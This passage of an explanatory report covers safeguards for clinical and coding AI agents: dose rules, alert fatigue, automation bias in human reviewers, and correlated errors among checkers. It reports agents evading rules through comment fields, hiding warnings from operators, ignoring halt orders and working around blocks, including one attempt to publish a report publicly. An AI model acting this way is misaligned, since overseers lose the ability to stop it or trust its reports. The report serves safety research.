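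Evidence on tenfold errors is weaker. *Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and Donnell, 2012) covers five years of these errors at one children's hospital, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* notes that the hospital's computer systems let many through. The closest estimate of a catch rate for children comes from an earlier version of the Leapfrog test. Between 2008 and 2010, systems at 41 children's hospitals caught 62% of potential medication errors of all kinds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CPOE effectiveness varies among pediatric hospitals*. The worst caught about 23% and the best 91%.

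A dose rule with a sensible upper limit should catch nearly every tenfold overdose, so missed overdoses probably result from missing or inactive rules, or from orders that bypass the rules. In *The vulnerabilities of computerized physician order entry systems*, testers entered known errors into 13 prescribing systems and found that whether a warning appeared could depend on how they entered the order. For example, an AI agent that wrote a dose in a comment field might avoid a rule that reads only the dose field.

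Tighter rules bring more interruptions. In *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts*, Balasuriya, Vyles and colleagues describe a children's intensive care service that introduced both types of alert. They report that prescribing errors fell but the alert rate rose from 0.3% to 3.4%.

Paula Hughes died in January 2022 after staff at a London hospital gave her paracetamol together with co-codamol, which also contains paracetamol. The coroner's report, *Paula Doreen Prevention of future deaths report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), says this happened three or four times before someone deleted the duplicate order, which two doctors, two nurses and a pharmacist had missed. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose* reports that the hospital's software could have warned them. NHS England assumed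 that the hospital had not switched the warning on, and thought it reasonably likely that the warning would have prevented the error.

Electronic prescribing can create duplicate orders. After one children's hospital introduced it, three of the four common types of prescribing error became less frequent within a year, but duplicate therapy became more frequent. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* suggests that this was likely because clinicians corrected an order by typing a new one and forgot to cancel the old one. An agent that revises its own orders could easily make the same mistake.

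### The wrong drug from a menu

None of the eight categories in the Leapfrog results tests whether the patient has any reason to take the drug. If a doctor picks the wrong medicine at a normal dose, the order passes unless that medicine conflicts with something in the patient's record.

Sidra Aliabase died in a London hospital on 10 May 2024, aged three weeks. She had been born at 27 weeks and was in intensive care. In her coroner's report, *Sidra Aliabase*, Wilcox (2026) found that on 8 May a doctor had prescribed sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride, at about five times the recommended dose for a baby of Sidra's size. The doctor told the court they had chosen the wrong drug from a drop-down menu. The phosphate lowered the calcium in Sidra's blood and slowed her heart, and an inherited heart condition made the effect worse.

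All the checks that Wilcox describes relied on people. Nurses should have checked the prescription when they gave the drug, and doctors should have reviewed prescriptions and blood results on their ward rounds. Both missed the error over several shifts. Blood tests showed low calcium from about 02:00 on 9 May, but staff did not recognise it until about 18:20. A pharmacist found the error at about 11:30, apparently the same day, and reached the prescribing doctor about three hours later.

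The pharmacist caught both parts of the error, saying that the dose was too high and that the drug should have been sodium chloride. The doctor reduced the dose but did not stop the phosphate, and did not tell the consultant who was trying to treat Sidra's slow heart rate.

Wilcox does not mention a software dose alert, so her report leaves open whether the hospital had one, whether it was active and whether the doctor overrode it. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's reply, *Inquest touching the death of Sidra Ibrahim (Sidra Aliabase)* (2026), does not describe one either. The hospital says the menu narrows as the prescriber types, and staff are now trained to type more letters before they choose. It also runs a monthly audit for prescriptions without a dose per kilogram, which a required-field rule could reject automatically.

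A dose range rule with an upper limit of twice the normal dose would have flagged this order, but only because the dose was wrong as well as the drug. The same menu choice at a normal dose of phosphate would have passed.

Selection errors seem to be common, although catch rates are hard to find. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, 18 of 23 prescribers named wrong selection from a drop-down list as a problem. The Pharmaceutical Journal cites a comparison at a London teaching hospital in which electronic prescribing led to fewer wrong doses and illegible orders but more wrong drugs. It also quotes a pharmacist who suggests requiring prescribers to type more letters before the menu appears. Typing "gaba" brings up both gabapentin and pregabalin, while "gabap" brings up only gabapentin.

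That would help a person whose hand slips, but a model that has selected the wrong drug will type its full name. Asking for the reason for the prescription may help with both kinds of error. Touchdose, a program used mainly for children, makes the prescriber choose the condition first and then offers suitable drugs and doses. In a before-and-after study by a team that included one of the program's developers, orders written with Touchdose had an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 7.1% for standard orders. These rates cover all prescribing errors. A model that had misdiagnosed the patient would still pass this check, because the drug would match the wrong condition.

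### How language models err with medicines

*Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) reports tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2 run in autumn 2023, so its results are now of historical interest. Each model wrote medication lists for seven fictional intensive care patients, and seven specialist pharmacists reviewed every list. The pharmacists saw potentially life-threatening advice in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4 and 57.1% of those of Claude-2.

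When the pharmacists rejected a medicine, they usually thought that a better choice existed or that the patient did not need the drug. They seldom called it an overt error. A dose range rule does not test whether the patient needs a drug or whether there is a better choice.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on real patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside. The researchers gave the model each patient's coded history and asked it to find medication problems and propose what to do. Of the initial 300 patients, 100 had triggered at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are fixed rules for risky prescribing. Another 100 had triggered none but were similar in age, sex and number of medicines. The last 100 had also triggered none, and the model had flagged half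 of them. The researchers removed records with poor data, and an experienced clinician graded the model's answers for the remaining 277 patients.

The clinician found that 206 patients had a problem that needed action. The model flagged all of them, and 12 of the 71 who had none. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 patients, and proposed the right action for 71 of those. Its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 it correctly did not flag.

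The researchers sorted the model's 178 failures into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without seeking specialist advice |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting all the heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, when together they made up the intended dose |
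| Stating false facts | 25 | Treating a brand of nitrate heart medicine as an opioid |
| Proposing unsafe steps towards a sound goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

A lookup in a medicines database would prevent some of the false facts, but those made up only 14% of the failures. Many of the others involved stopping a drug or restarting an old one at an ordinary dose. Dose rules check what a prescriber orders, so they don't apply when the prescriber cancels a drug. In the one failure that could have caused severe harm, the model advised stopping verapamil immediately without recognising that the patient took it to control their heart rate. A simple duplicate rule could also make the ramipril error.

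The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused mild harm or none if someone had followed the advice without further review. Some failures were also inconsistent across runs. When the researchers reran the model on patients it had not flagged the first time, it flagged them 37% of the time.

These results probably overstate the model's performance, because the clinician saw its answers before forming a judgement. But the model had no free-text notes or reference books, and much stronger models are now available. The sample also had a much higher proportion of risky cases than an ordinary practice would, so the percentages do not apply to NHS patients as a whole.

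### AI that renews prescriptions

Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than writing one. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded injections and drugs for pain and ADHD. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

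The list of medicines is a permitted-values rule that limits harm by excluding some of the riskiest drugs. Restricting the system to renewals also removes most chances of a tenfold dosing error or a wrong drug, provided the software copies the doctor's earlier order exactly. The main remaining danger is outdated information. A dose that was right last year may be too high if the patient's kidney function has since declined, and the renewal will look the same as the previous one.

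The 250 reviews would almost certainly include an error that affects one renewal in 50, but would have only about a 22% chance of including one that affects one in 1,000.

### Radiology agents under three levels of safeguard

The newest and most detailed test of safety rules on clinical agents concerns records rather than prescriptions. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) simulated a radiology department with fictional patients and documents in German. Agents recorded whether someone had communicated a finding, prepared the radiology part of a draft for a cancer meeting, and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans.

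The researchers wrote 48 scenarios, 16 for each job. For 43 of them, they made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The statements contained no hidden instructions, so the study did not test hacking. Six agents worked through all 91 versions under each level of safeguard, for a total of 1,638 attempts. Two of the agents were closed commercial models (GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5), and four were open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3).

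At the lowest level, the software checked only basics such as the agent's permissions, the format of its entries and whether they concerned the right patient. The second level added 11 fixed rules that tested, for example, whether a cited document existed and was the current version, and whether the records supported a claim that someone had communicated a finding. The third level added a model, Gemma-4-31B, that compared each proposed entry with the documents. An agent could revise a blocked action twice.

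Three radiologists had decided in advance which errors were severe, meaning that the errors could immediately affect a patient's care. One example was recording a treatable finding on the wrong side.

| Safeguards | Attempts with at least one severe error |
|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 19.4% |
| Basic checks and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Basic checks, fixed rules and model checker | 13.2% |

The two added layers together removed about a third of the severe errors. The effect of the rules alone was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. The choice of agent mattered more. With only basic checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made severe errors in 7.3% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%.

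In one case where a rule worked, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and the records did not show that anyone had reported it to the clinical team. GLM-5.3 recorded this correctly, but added a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray that staff had already passed on by telephone. This could have made a reader think the clot was already known. The rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination. GLM-5.3 then removed the X-ray finding and asked for someone to report the clot.

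Misleading documents were harder to handle. They raised the rate of severe errors from 14.9% to 25.0% when only basic checks were in place. Even with every safeguard on, 17.4% of cases with misleading documents ended in a severe error. A letter that names the wrong side can be genuine, current and about the right patient, so rules about a document's origin may not catch it.

The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of cases, whether or not they went on to make a severe error, so they had not simply overlooked the contradiction. Of the severely wrong statements they wrote, 58% cited that document as their source, so these errors came with a proper reference, as the old weight of 12 kg did.

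In 24% of the attempts where a safeguard rightly blocked something, a severe error still remained at the end. Sometimes the agent removed only the claim that triggered the rule and resubmitted the rest, much as Sidra's doctor lowered the dose of the wrong drug. A message that names one fault may lead the recipient to fix that fault without checking for others.

About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but these false alarms did not measurably reduce the share of tasks completed correctly, because agents could revise and resubmit. If each block went to a radiologist instead, the same false alarm rate would take up a lot of staff time. The error rates depend on the invented scenarios, so they do not predict how often agents would err in a real department.

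### Errors that models catch and fixed rules miss

The same experiment offers evidence for using models as checkers. Adding the model to the fixed rules reduced severe errors by a further 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The model could compare the meaning of an entry with its source, for example to check whether a "possible" finding had become a definite one. But it may miss errors that another model accepts as correct. Replacing it with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 brought no further reduction in a test on two of the agents.

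The NHS study supports the same conclusion. The researchers included only 100 patients who had triggered one of the ten fixed indicators, so of the 206 patients with real problems, the model flagged at least 106 whom the indicators had missed. But ten indicators are a small set of rules, and a full commercial database would probably have caught some of these cases.

The largest trial, which Normand and colleagues summarise, was a study by Korom and colleagues of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. It tested a system based on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' decisions. Clinicians with access to the system made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. The researchers found no case in which its advice caused harm, but differences in patients' short-term outcomes were small and not statistically significant.

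A fixed rule can be a hard block because its behaviour is predictable. The NHS model gave different answers for many patients from one run to the next, so it is better suited to flagging possible problems for a clinician to review. In the 20 kg child's case, a fixed maximum should still reject 3,000 mg every time, while a model could flag that the 12 kg in the old note no longer matches the child's chart.

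## Warnings that rely on a person to stop

A soft block, like most medication alerts, prevents an error only if someone heeds it. Its designers assume that the person who submitted the action knows what they meant to do and will notice that they did something else if given a moment to look.

### Why a pause suits slips

Norman thought people catch their own slips by comparing what they did with what they intended, and a warning prompts them to make that comparison. If a nurse means to set a pump to 5 ml an hour but types 50, a message showing 50 gives her a second chance to notice the extra zero.

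If a nurse has misread the prescription and believes that 50 ml an hour is right, a message asking her to confirm that rate shows her the number she expects, and she confirms it. A warning that adds a fact, such as a usual maximum of 10 ml an hour, can still help, but only if she is willing to doubt her reading.

Prescribers' responses to one genetic alert fit this pattern. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes software that warned prescribers when a patient's genes were likely to slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and, judging from the paper's figures, only about 4% of the rest. Earlier use without harm may be a good reason to continue, so many of these overrides may have been right.

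### How often prescribers override alerts

A systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
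| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk in older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

A high override rate may reflect false alarms rather than prescribers ignoring danger. In a study by Wong and colleagues, included in the review, prescribers overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. Out of 1,000 alerts, that would mean 930 overrides, about 826 of them right and 104 wrong, so more than four fifths of the alerts would have been false alarms. Even if all 70 accepted alerts pointed to real errors, the warnings would have stopped only 70 of 174 errors, or 40%.

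*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives more recent figures from one hospital, where mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The type of alert explains only part of the difference, because the hospital used each type for different problems. Dosing errors mostly triggered warnings. A drug that did not suit the patient's condition often triggered only a reminder, even though such a mismatch could reveal a wrong choice from a menu.

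### How false alarms teach people to dismiss warnings

Suppose one order in 1,000 contains an error, and a warning catches 90% of the errors but also goes off for 5% of correct orders. Out of 10,000 orders, it will flag nine errors and about 500 correct orders. Someone who dismisses every warning without reading it will be right 98% of the time and finish work earlier.

Clinicians call the result alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts becomes a habit, so people also miss the ones that could prevent harm. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives the example of a large academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. The centre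 withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the number of alerts by 75%, which would leave 12 per admission. Even if the redesign kept all four important alerts, two thirds of those 12 would be false alarms.

It is harder to show that seeing many alerts causes people to override them. In an older study, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those who had received fewer. The first group may have treated more patients with kidney disease and had better reasons to override the alerts. But reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate, so good reasons probably explain only some of them.

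### Making an override take effort

Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of soft warnings with a single click. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the screen may have trained traders to do this.

Retyping the order, as ESMA recommends, is a good way to catch typing errors if software compares the two entries, because a trader who added a zero the first time is unlikely to do it again. But it is poor at catching mistaken beliefs, because a trader who has misread her client's instructions will enter the same wrong number twice.

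ESMA does not cite a trial of this method. The closest evidence is a randomised experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

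In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to do extra typing to correct the AI rejected fewer of its figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Effort seems to discourage whichever choice requires it. ESMA would instead require the effort from people who go ahead despite a warning. Retyping would therefore probably reduce overrides, but it might deter justified ones as well as mistaken ones.

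### When a model drafts and a person approves

A doctor who approves a letter that a model wrote cannot catch errors by comparing it with what she meant to write, because she had no wording in mind. She has to check the letter against the patient's record or work out what she would have written, which is the work the draft was supposed to save her. She may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

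Some errors are still easy to see. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of the figures with typing errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what should count as emissions. These reviewers were online workers without special training, but the pattern resembles the one for people's own errors. Reviewers who don't fully understand a rule can still spot a garbled number, but they have no reason to object to a number that breaks the rule.

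Experts miss errors too. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Ninety per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

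AI training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

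The researchers gave half of the doctors advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the six patients. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given advice without errors. The gap was probably about twice as large on the three affected patients, since the advice on the other three was sound. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

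In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate on the screen. The model made their estimates more accurate on average. But a laboratory also needs to know whether a sample has at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of genetic test. On that question, the experts switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one 38 times, and from a wrong answer to the model's right one 29 times.

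The 38 spoiled answers are about 7% of the 560 that the experts gave with AI. The rate would be higher among cases where the expert was right and the model was wrong, the only cases where this error can happen. But people do not always give the same estimate twice, so the model may not have caused every change. A ten-second limit on half of the images did not make spoiled answers more frequent, but it increased their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points.

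Experience helped a little in this study. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance on the model from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), and experts with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience had a larger effect among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms.

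| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers supplied the advice and made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Real systems may earn trust the same way, by being right most of the time.

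Fluent writing can make errors harder to see. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed answers from several language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. They often confused qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the material became denser, they relied more on how an answer looked, and accepted wrong answers that were well written and had plausible citations. The study does not report what share of errors they caught.

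Other studies are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of dictated notes can usually compare them with something definite, such as a recording or their memory of what they said. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a model's draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

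Doctors may also rely less on AI when they see the patient themselves. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, which can mean hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

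Anthropic measured attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

The testers worked in a test environment and may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the result fits the medical evidence, and these commands were not even plausible errors.

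### When an agent receives the warning

Fatigue may matter less when a warning goes to an agent instead of a person, but the agent still has to act on it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with messages from a server that agents had logged in to for routine work. When a message told automated agents to withdraw, four of the five models did so in 55% to 100% of the attempts in which they received it. The fifth, an open model, mostly failed to engage with the message.

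A milder message advised caution but let the agents continue. They continued, and in 100 attempts none of them mentioned the warning to its operator. If a firm sends such warnings only to its agents, its staff may never learn about them.

Agents that had already started work were harder to stop. Munirathinam sent GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini an order to halt after their first or second command, and they carried on in all 40 attempts. They did not mention the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. In a later test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of attempts. All of these models are now old. Software outside the agent stopped it in all 120 attempts by ending the session when it detected the order.

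*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) may help to explain how a model can recognise a warning and still ignore it. The researchers gave three mid-sized open models tasks in which one available action broke the rules. Sometimes a model correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still favoured it when choosing what to do next. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity. Changes that pushed a model's judgement towards blocking had only 1% to 4% as much effect on its choice of action as changes aimed at the choice itself. Asking an agent "Are you sure?" might therefore produce the right answer without changing what the agent does.

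Newer models do respond to reminders, at least in one artificial test. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built puzzles in which an agent reads records and can then travel back in time once to change something. Anything it has read becomes fixed, so reading the wrong record can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 often read that record. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these errors, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. People, by contrast, tend to pay less attention to a message they see constantly. Zhang's test does not show how the agents would respond to hundreds of false alarms.

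An agent may also treat a warning as an obstacle and look for another way to proceed. Anthropic says that when its automated check blocks a command, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. But the alternative can be worse. In one case inside the company, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the check stopped it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that in most of the unintended actions it had found on real websites, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

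As one safeguard, Anthropic's software counts blocked actions and goes back to asking the user for approval after three in a row or 20 in a session. Making the agent re-enter its order would help much less, since the agent can copy the wrong figure from its own earlier work.

### Asking reviewers to decide first

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the model's can compare the two. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that answering first reduces over-reliance on AI.

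People who judge a case before seeing a model's answer can still be misled by it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images, then saw a model's answer and could change their own. They corrected 184 wrong answers and changed 59 right ones to wrong ones, or about three corrections for each new error. The benefit was much smaller when the researchers used an independent standard and counted only the 27 unambiguous images. On that measure, participants corrected 61 answers and spoiled 40, or about 1.5 corrections for each new error.

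Deciding first also means doing much of the work twice, so it is more practical when the answer is short. For a payment, a clerk could enter the payee and amount from the invoice without seeing the model's version, and software could compare the two. That comparison would catch a swapped payee, which the clerk might miss on an approval screen if the name and amount looked normal.

### Linking claims to their sources

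Reviewers defer to AI more when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The AI's explanations do not reliably solve this and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. But research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link from each statement to the exact line of a scan report should therefore help more than a paragraph of reasoning, although this research did not test such links.

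Links help only if the reviewer opens them and the source is right. In the radiology experiment, a reviewer who followed the agents' references would often have found apparent support for the agents' errors. Links also cannot reveal an omission, because a missing statement has no link. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the source and look for what the draft leaves out.

### Reserving review for high-stakes cases

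People should be able to give each request more attention when they get fewer of them. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Users may read plans more carefully, or they may have more reasons to want changes to a plan.

Reducing the number of requests is unlikely to be enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Someone reviewing a high-stakes action also needs time and an independent source to check it against.

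Someone must also decide which actions are high-stakes. Software can easily select payments above £10,000 or commands that delete data. But a model may repeat an error across actions that are all small and routine, like the mispriced trades that each passed the limits on single orders. Exempting small payments from review is safer if the firm compares their running total with what it owes.

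## Second checkers that share the first one's errors

Many firms require a second signature on large payments, and hospitals ask a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. The second person is there to notice what the first missed. Suppose each of two clerks misses 5% of wrong payments, and the second is no more likely to miss a payment that the first missed than any other. Out of 4,000 wrong payments, the first clerk would miss 200. The second would miss 5% of those, so 10 would get through, or 1 in 400.

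### How correlation weakens a second check

The clerks may instead tend to miss the same payments, perhaps because both find one supplier's invoices confusing. The correlation between their failures, *ρ*, is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the clerks always miss the same payments. If each misses a share *p* of errors, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share both checkers would miss by coincidence. The second is the extra share they miss because they fail on the same cases.

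| Correlation | Share of errors both clerks miss | Missed out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 400 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 138 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 70 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 38 | 105 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 200 |

Even a small correlation does a lot of harm. At 0.1, nearly three times as many errors get through as with independent clerks.

Independence can also matter more than skill. A second clerk who misses 5% of errors, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first clerk's, lets 105 wrong payments through. An independent clerk who misses half of them would let 100 through.

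For checkers with different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If either checker can stop an action, the share of errors that both miss cannot exceed the lower of their two miss rates. Adding a second checker therefore cannot let more errors through, but it can waste time or give false confidence.

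### Double checks by people

People's errors are not independent either. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 72 examiners on pairs of fingerprints, many of them difficult. When both prints came from the same finger, the examiners wrongly ruled out a match 8.8% of the time. If these errors had been independent, a second examiner would have repeated about 8.8% of the first one's errors. The researchers estimated the actual figure at 19.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.11.

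These examiners worked separately, so they did not influence each other, but some of the pairs they compared were more misleading than others. When the same examiners looked again about seven months later, they repeated 30.1% of their errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.23. A second examiner was therefore a better check than a second look by the same one, but both caught fewer errors than independent checks would have. Examiners also made the opposite error, declaring six false matches, but no two examiners made the same one.

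Most second checks at work are less separate than this. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) describes observations of 298 nurses at a children's hospital. Second nurses independently checked only 36 (1%) of the 3,563 doses that required a double check. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer she should find. Required double checks had no significant association with fewer errors, although each took an average of 6.4 minutes.

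*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports that teams made 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

A hospital can reduce this kind of dependence by having the second nurse compare the prepared medicine with the original order before hearing what the first nurse found, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research, recommends. This will not help when the order misleads everyone who reads it.

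### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming. Several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority result. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 runs and their failures were independent, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

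Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Recruiting students from two universities did not prevent these shared mistakes. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave similar answers.

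Knight and Leveson's result meant that engineers could not calculate a system's reliability by assuming independent failures, though they did not conclude that voting was useless. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove one-off faults more easily than common ones, which would make the remaining faults more correlated.

Writing every program several times is expensive, so N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again, now that language models write code cheaply. Several versions from one model are unlikely to be more independent than programs written by 27 different students.

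### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors between models. It compares models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. In the other set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

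Models from the same company were more likely to agree on wrong answers. More accurate models were too, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. A firm that replaces its second model with a more accurate one may therefore reduce that model's errors but make them more correlated with the first model's.

The correlation *ρ* depends on how often two models are wrong on the same cases, while these agreement rates show how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The difference matters if software compares the two answers. If one model reads a £1,200 invoice as £1,700 and the other reads it as £7,200, the software will find a discrepancy, but if both read £1,700, it won't. A second model that only approves or rejects the first one's answer gives less information, because any error it misses looks like agreement.

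Using one model to check another's work also creates a more general bias. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because the grader marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same error. The grades understated the accuracy of better models, because the grader sometimes marked their correct answers as wrong.

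### Nine judges and two votes

Correlation also limits what a firm gains from asking more models. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent voters:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

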